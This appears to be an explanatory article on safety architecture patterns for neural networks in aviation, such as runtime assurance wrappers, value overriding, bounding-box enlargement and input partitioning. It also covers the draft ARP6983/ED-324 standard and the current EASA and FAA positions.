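Runtime assurance extends the combination of a monitor and a backup by putting the AI inside a trusted "wrapper" of one or more monitors, a switch and at least one alternative function. The monitors receive trusted inputs and check for invalid data, abnormal outputs or signs that the program is running incorrectly.

This design is attractive because it lets a company use a function that could not be approved to the required level on its own. The paper describes the evidence that this works in aviation as compelling, and cites an automatic system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. That system's monitor has the well-defined job of detecting when the aircraft is about to hit terrain. Specifying what a monitor for a neural network should look for is much harder. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned. Others check whether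 the aircraft is within the conditions the AI was designed for, which requires a complete description of those conditions. Neither kind would necessarily catch an ordinary-looking image that the network gets wrong.

Designers also have to decide what counts as part of the AI. A network usually has conventional software around it, which might reject blank camera frames and adjust the rest before passing them to the network. The monitor needs similar checks. If it used the same prepared images, it would depend on software developed to the AI's lower standard. The team would then have to raise the assurance of that software too, which is the kind of work they added the wrapper to avoid. One solution is a separate, trusted function that checks the inputs for both the network and the monitor.

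If the wrapper must meet level A, current processes impose three conditions:

1. The team must develop the AI to at least level C, and can claim this reduction only once in the design.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the AI, under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the AI may cause the monitor to fail.

The "only once" rule prevents designers from counting protection twice. Suppose an aircraft has a second, independent landing system, and its designers have used it to justify lowering the whole camera-based system from level A to level C. They can't then add a wrapper inside the camera-based system to justify lowering the network's level again.

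The authors thought the third condition was achievable in principle, because engineers know how to isolate one piece of software from another. They were unsure whether an AI function could meet either of the other two. The second is especially demanding because even a very good monitor fails it if there is just one kind of error it can't detect.

If the switch has several alternatives to choose from, it may have to make decisions under uncertainty, and the software for that could be as hard to assure as the AI. But if engineers can state the switching rule precisely, they may be able to prove mathematically that the software follows it, even if that software is a neural network.

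### Value overriding

Some AI components output an estimate of uncertainty with each answer. In value overriding, conventional software replaces the answer with a safe value when the uncertainty is too high. Groß and colleagues proposed this for self-driving cars in 2022. For example, a car might estimate the friction between its tyres and the road, and use a worst-case figure if the estimate is too uncertain. Adaptive versions also change the uncertainty limit according to the situation, so it might be higher on an empty road than near a school.

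Groß and colleagues argued that a car which always assumed the worst would perform unacceptably. Some rough figures show why. A car's braking distance is

v² ÷ (2μg),

where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), a car needs about 29 metres to stop on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.7. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 204 metres. A car that always allowed for ice would have to leave a gap of 200 metres in July.

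Aviation deliberately keeps some of the margin that this pattern gives up, because the fail-safe design principles for large aircraft include safety margins for undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions. To reduce the margin in situations that seem safe, a designer has to show that the aircraft still behaves acceptably at every margin down to the smallest. Reductions across aircraft, air traffic control and airports can also add up, making the whole operation riskier than the one regulators approved.

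The pattern's requirements are also circular. The system must perceive its surroundings correctly to know that a situation is low-risk, but the pattern is used because the system's perception isn't fully trustworthy. Existing sensors may be able to resolve this in particular cases, but not in general.

Fenn and colleagues thought the pattern was unlikely to be acceptable in its current form, especially at the higher assurance levels. The argument about margins applies most strongly to the adaptive versions, which accept more uncertainty to gain performance. Overconfidence is a problem for every version. If the network places the runway 50 metres too far left and reports low uncertainty, nothing triggers the override. Even if something did, the safe value would be unclear because, unlike friction, a runway's position has no obvious worst case.

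### Function modification

Another approach is to correct the AI's output before any other part of the system uses it. In the paper's example, which Schuster and colleagues proposed for cars in 2022, a network draws a box around each object in a camera image. If the box covers only half of a pedestrian, the car may pass too close, so conventional software enlarges every box.

The amount of enlargement depends on how accurately the network placed its boxes during training. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

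IoU = area where the predicted and true boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover.

Scores range from 0, for a box that misses the object entirely, to 1, for a perfect box. Suppose both boxes are 10 units square, and the predicted one is 2 units too far left. They overlap by 80 square units and cover 120 in total, so the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. Widening the predicted box from 10 units to 14, while keeping its centre where it is, would make it cover the object. Schuster and colleagues proved how much enlargement guarantees that the box covers the object, for every IoU they obtained in training.

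The proof applies only when the IoU is above zero. If the network doesn't detect an object, it draws no box, so the software has nothing to enlarge. An aircraft with this protection might avoid a drone whose position it had misjudged slightly but still hit one it hadn't detected. False detections also remain, and swerving to avoid something that isn't there may create a new hazard.

Even for detected objects, the guarantee relies on evidence that the network will behave in service as it did in development. The authors thought function modification might not be enough without other protection. They suggested adding a second channel with different sensors and a different detection method, or a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. A second channel directly addresses the case of the missed drone, provided it detects the drone that the first channel missed.

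### Input partitioning and selection

A system can also send different inputs to different channels, at least one of which contains no AI. Damour and colleagues designed such a system in 2021 for ACAS-Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Their design uses neural networks for situations they handle well and a lookup table of stored advice where the developers found the networks perform poorly.

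The networks and the table handle different inputs, so if either fails, some situations get no advice. Because the table can't take over from the networks as a backup would, the whole arrangement is a single channel for assurance purposes. If the function needs level A, then the networks, the table and the logic that chooses between them all need it too.

The developers also have to show that the networks and the table agree for some set of inputs. Damour and colleagues did this with formal verification, a mathematical proof about the software's behaviour. ACAS-Xu is well suited to such proofs because its inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The proof would be much harder for software that processes camera images.

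The table, or any conventional software used instead, must itself be correct and equivalent to the AI. If that software could do the whole job, a company might reasonably ask why it needs the networks. In ACAS-Xu, the networks' advantage is that they use much less memory and power than lookup tables. Fenn and colleagues told the 2023 symposium that performance might be the only major benefit of some of the new patterns.

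### Three recommendations

The paper ends with three proposals for further work. The first is a catalogue of patterns, and possibly combinations of them, for systems that contain untrusted technology. The second is a framework for assessing whether a proposed pattern is credible, including how much assurance each part needs. The third is a set of assurance case patterns to go with the catalogue, so that engineers who choose a design also get a reusable outline of its safety argument.

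The last of these connects the paper to Fenn's earlier work on safety cases. For runtime assurance, the outline could use the three level A conditions as its main sub-goals. A team with no evidence for the second condition would then see the gap before spending years on the design.

The Safe System Architecting Working Group, which Fenn was co-chairing in February 2025, has similar aims, though it is not specifically about AI. The Safety-Critical Systems Club set it up in 2024 with the architecture group of INCOSE UK, a systems engineering organisation. The group intends to write practical safety guidance for system architects. It also wants design models that can supply material for the safety case, and ways to measure an architecture against safety goals. The club's description of the group does not present it as a response to the 2023 paper.

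### The standard, three years on

The paper was prompted by AS6983, a planned "process standard" for aviation products that implement AI. The standard is now called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, and its subject has narrowed, with a title that refers only to machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An older version of the page gave the end of 2025. The first ballot at SAE brought in about 1,800 comments for the committee to resolve, according to SAE International & EUROCAE.

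It is unclear whether Fenn was a member of the committee. The 2023 slides describe the authors as members, but a footnote in the paper says that only two of the four were, and doesn't name them.

The draft addresses one difficulty the paper raised about runtime assurance, which is deciding what counts as part of the AI. It defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them, and treats the constituent as a single entity for assurance. By the paper's reasoning, a monitor that needs a higher assurance level should be kept outside the constituent.

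For the constituent itself, the draft relies on learning assurance, which means planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model to show that the model meets its requirements and handles inputs it has not seen before. Conventional software tests are a poor substitute. Engineers learn a good deal about ordinary code from test coverage, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

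The first issue leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is covering in separate reports. Further reports on example applications and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

### What regulators will accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first rules on AI on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, according to its conference paper (EASA, 2026). These rules set general requirements, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it is deliberately limiting how critical an AI system can be at first.

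Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that EASA will initially accept only machine learning that contains no level A or B items. It also allows no reduction in assurance simply because the machine learning is one part of a larger system.

Read strictly, that second restriction might rule out most of the designs in the 2023 paper, because they depend on giving the AI a lower level than the function as a whole. Under a narrower reading, which seems more likely, designers can't claim a reduction merely because other equipment surrounds the network, but they still can if an independent monitor meets the existing conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not discuss this difference, which would decide whether runtime assurance makes it possible to use a level C network in a level A function.

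The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead worked from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. The FAA and Collins agreed on how the company could show that the network complied with existing regulations. The network performed a level D function, and the pilot could ignore its advice. Like the networks in ACAS-Xu, it saved computing, and being part of a larger system did not reduce the assurance it needed. The project shows that a regulator can accept evidence for a neural network, but the function's low level makes it a weak test of the paper's concerns about critical functions.

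The FAA also has doubts about the draft standard, which it thinks puts too much emphasis on how a team develops a model and too little on the finished product. It wants measurements of the trained model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs and how much they change when an input changes slightly. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues had noted a related problem, the lack of guidance on what evidence would justify confidence in a design that contained AI.

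These developments make the first of the three conditions for runtime assurance look more achievable than in 2023. The standard will offer a route to level C once the committee publishes it and regulators accept it.

There is less progress on the second condition, that the monitor must detect every failure, because each type of monitor still covers only some of the risks. Today, pilots deal with many of the problems designers did not expect. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. A wrapper can respond only to conditions its monitors recognise, and only with alternatives its designers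 provided.

Many of the AI systems now on show keep a person in charge. Ryan reports that EASA exhibited 10 systems, chosen from 50 entries, at a conference in September 2026. One helps crews compare their options during a flight, and its developer stresses that the pilot still makes the decision. But EASA (2026) is also preparing for aircraft without that safeguard, with draft guidance released in June that extends to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.
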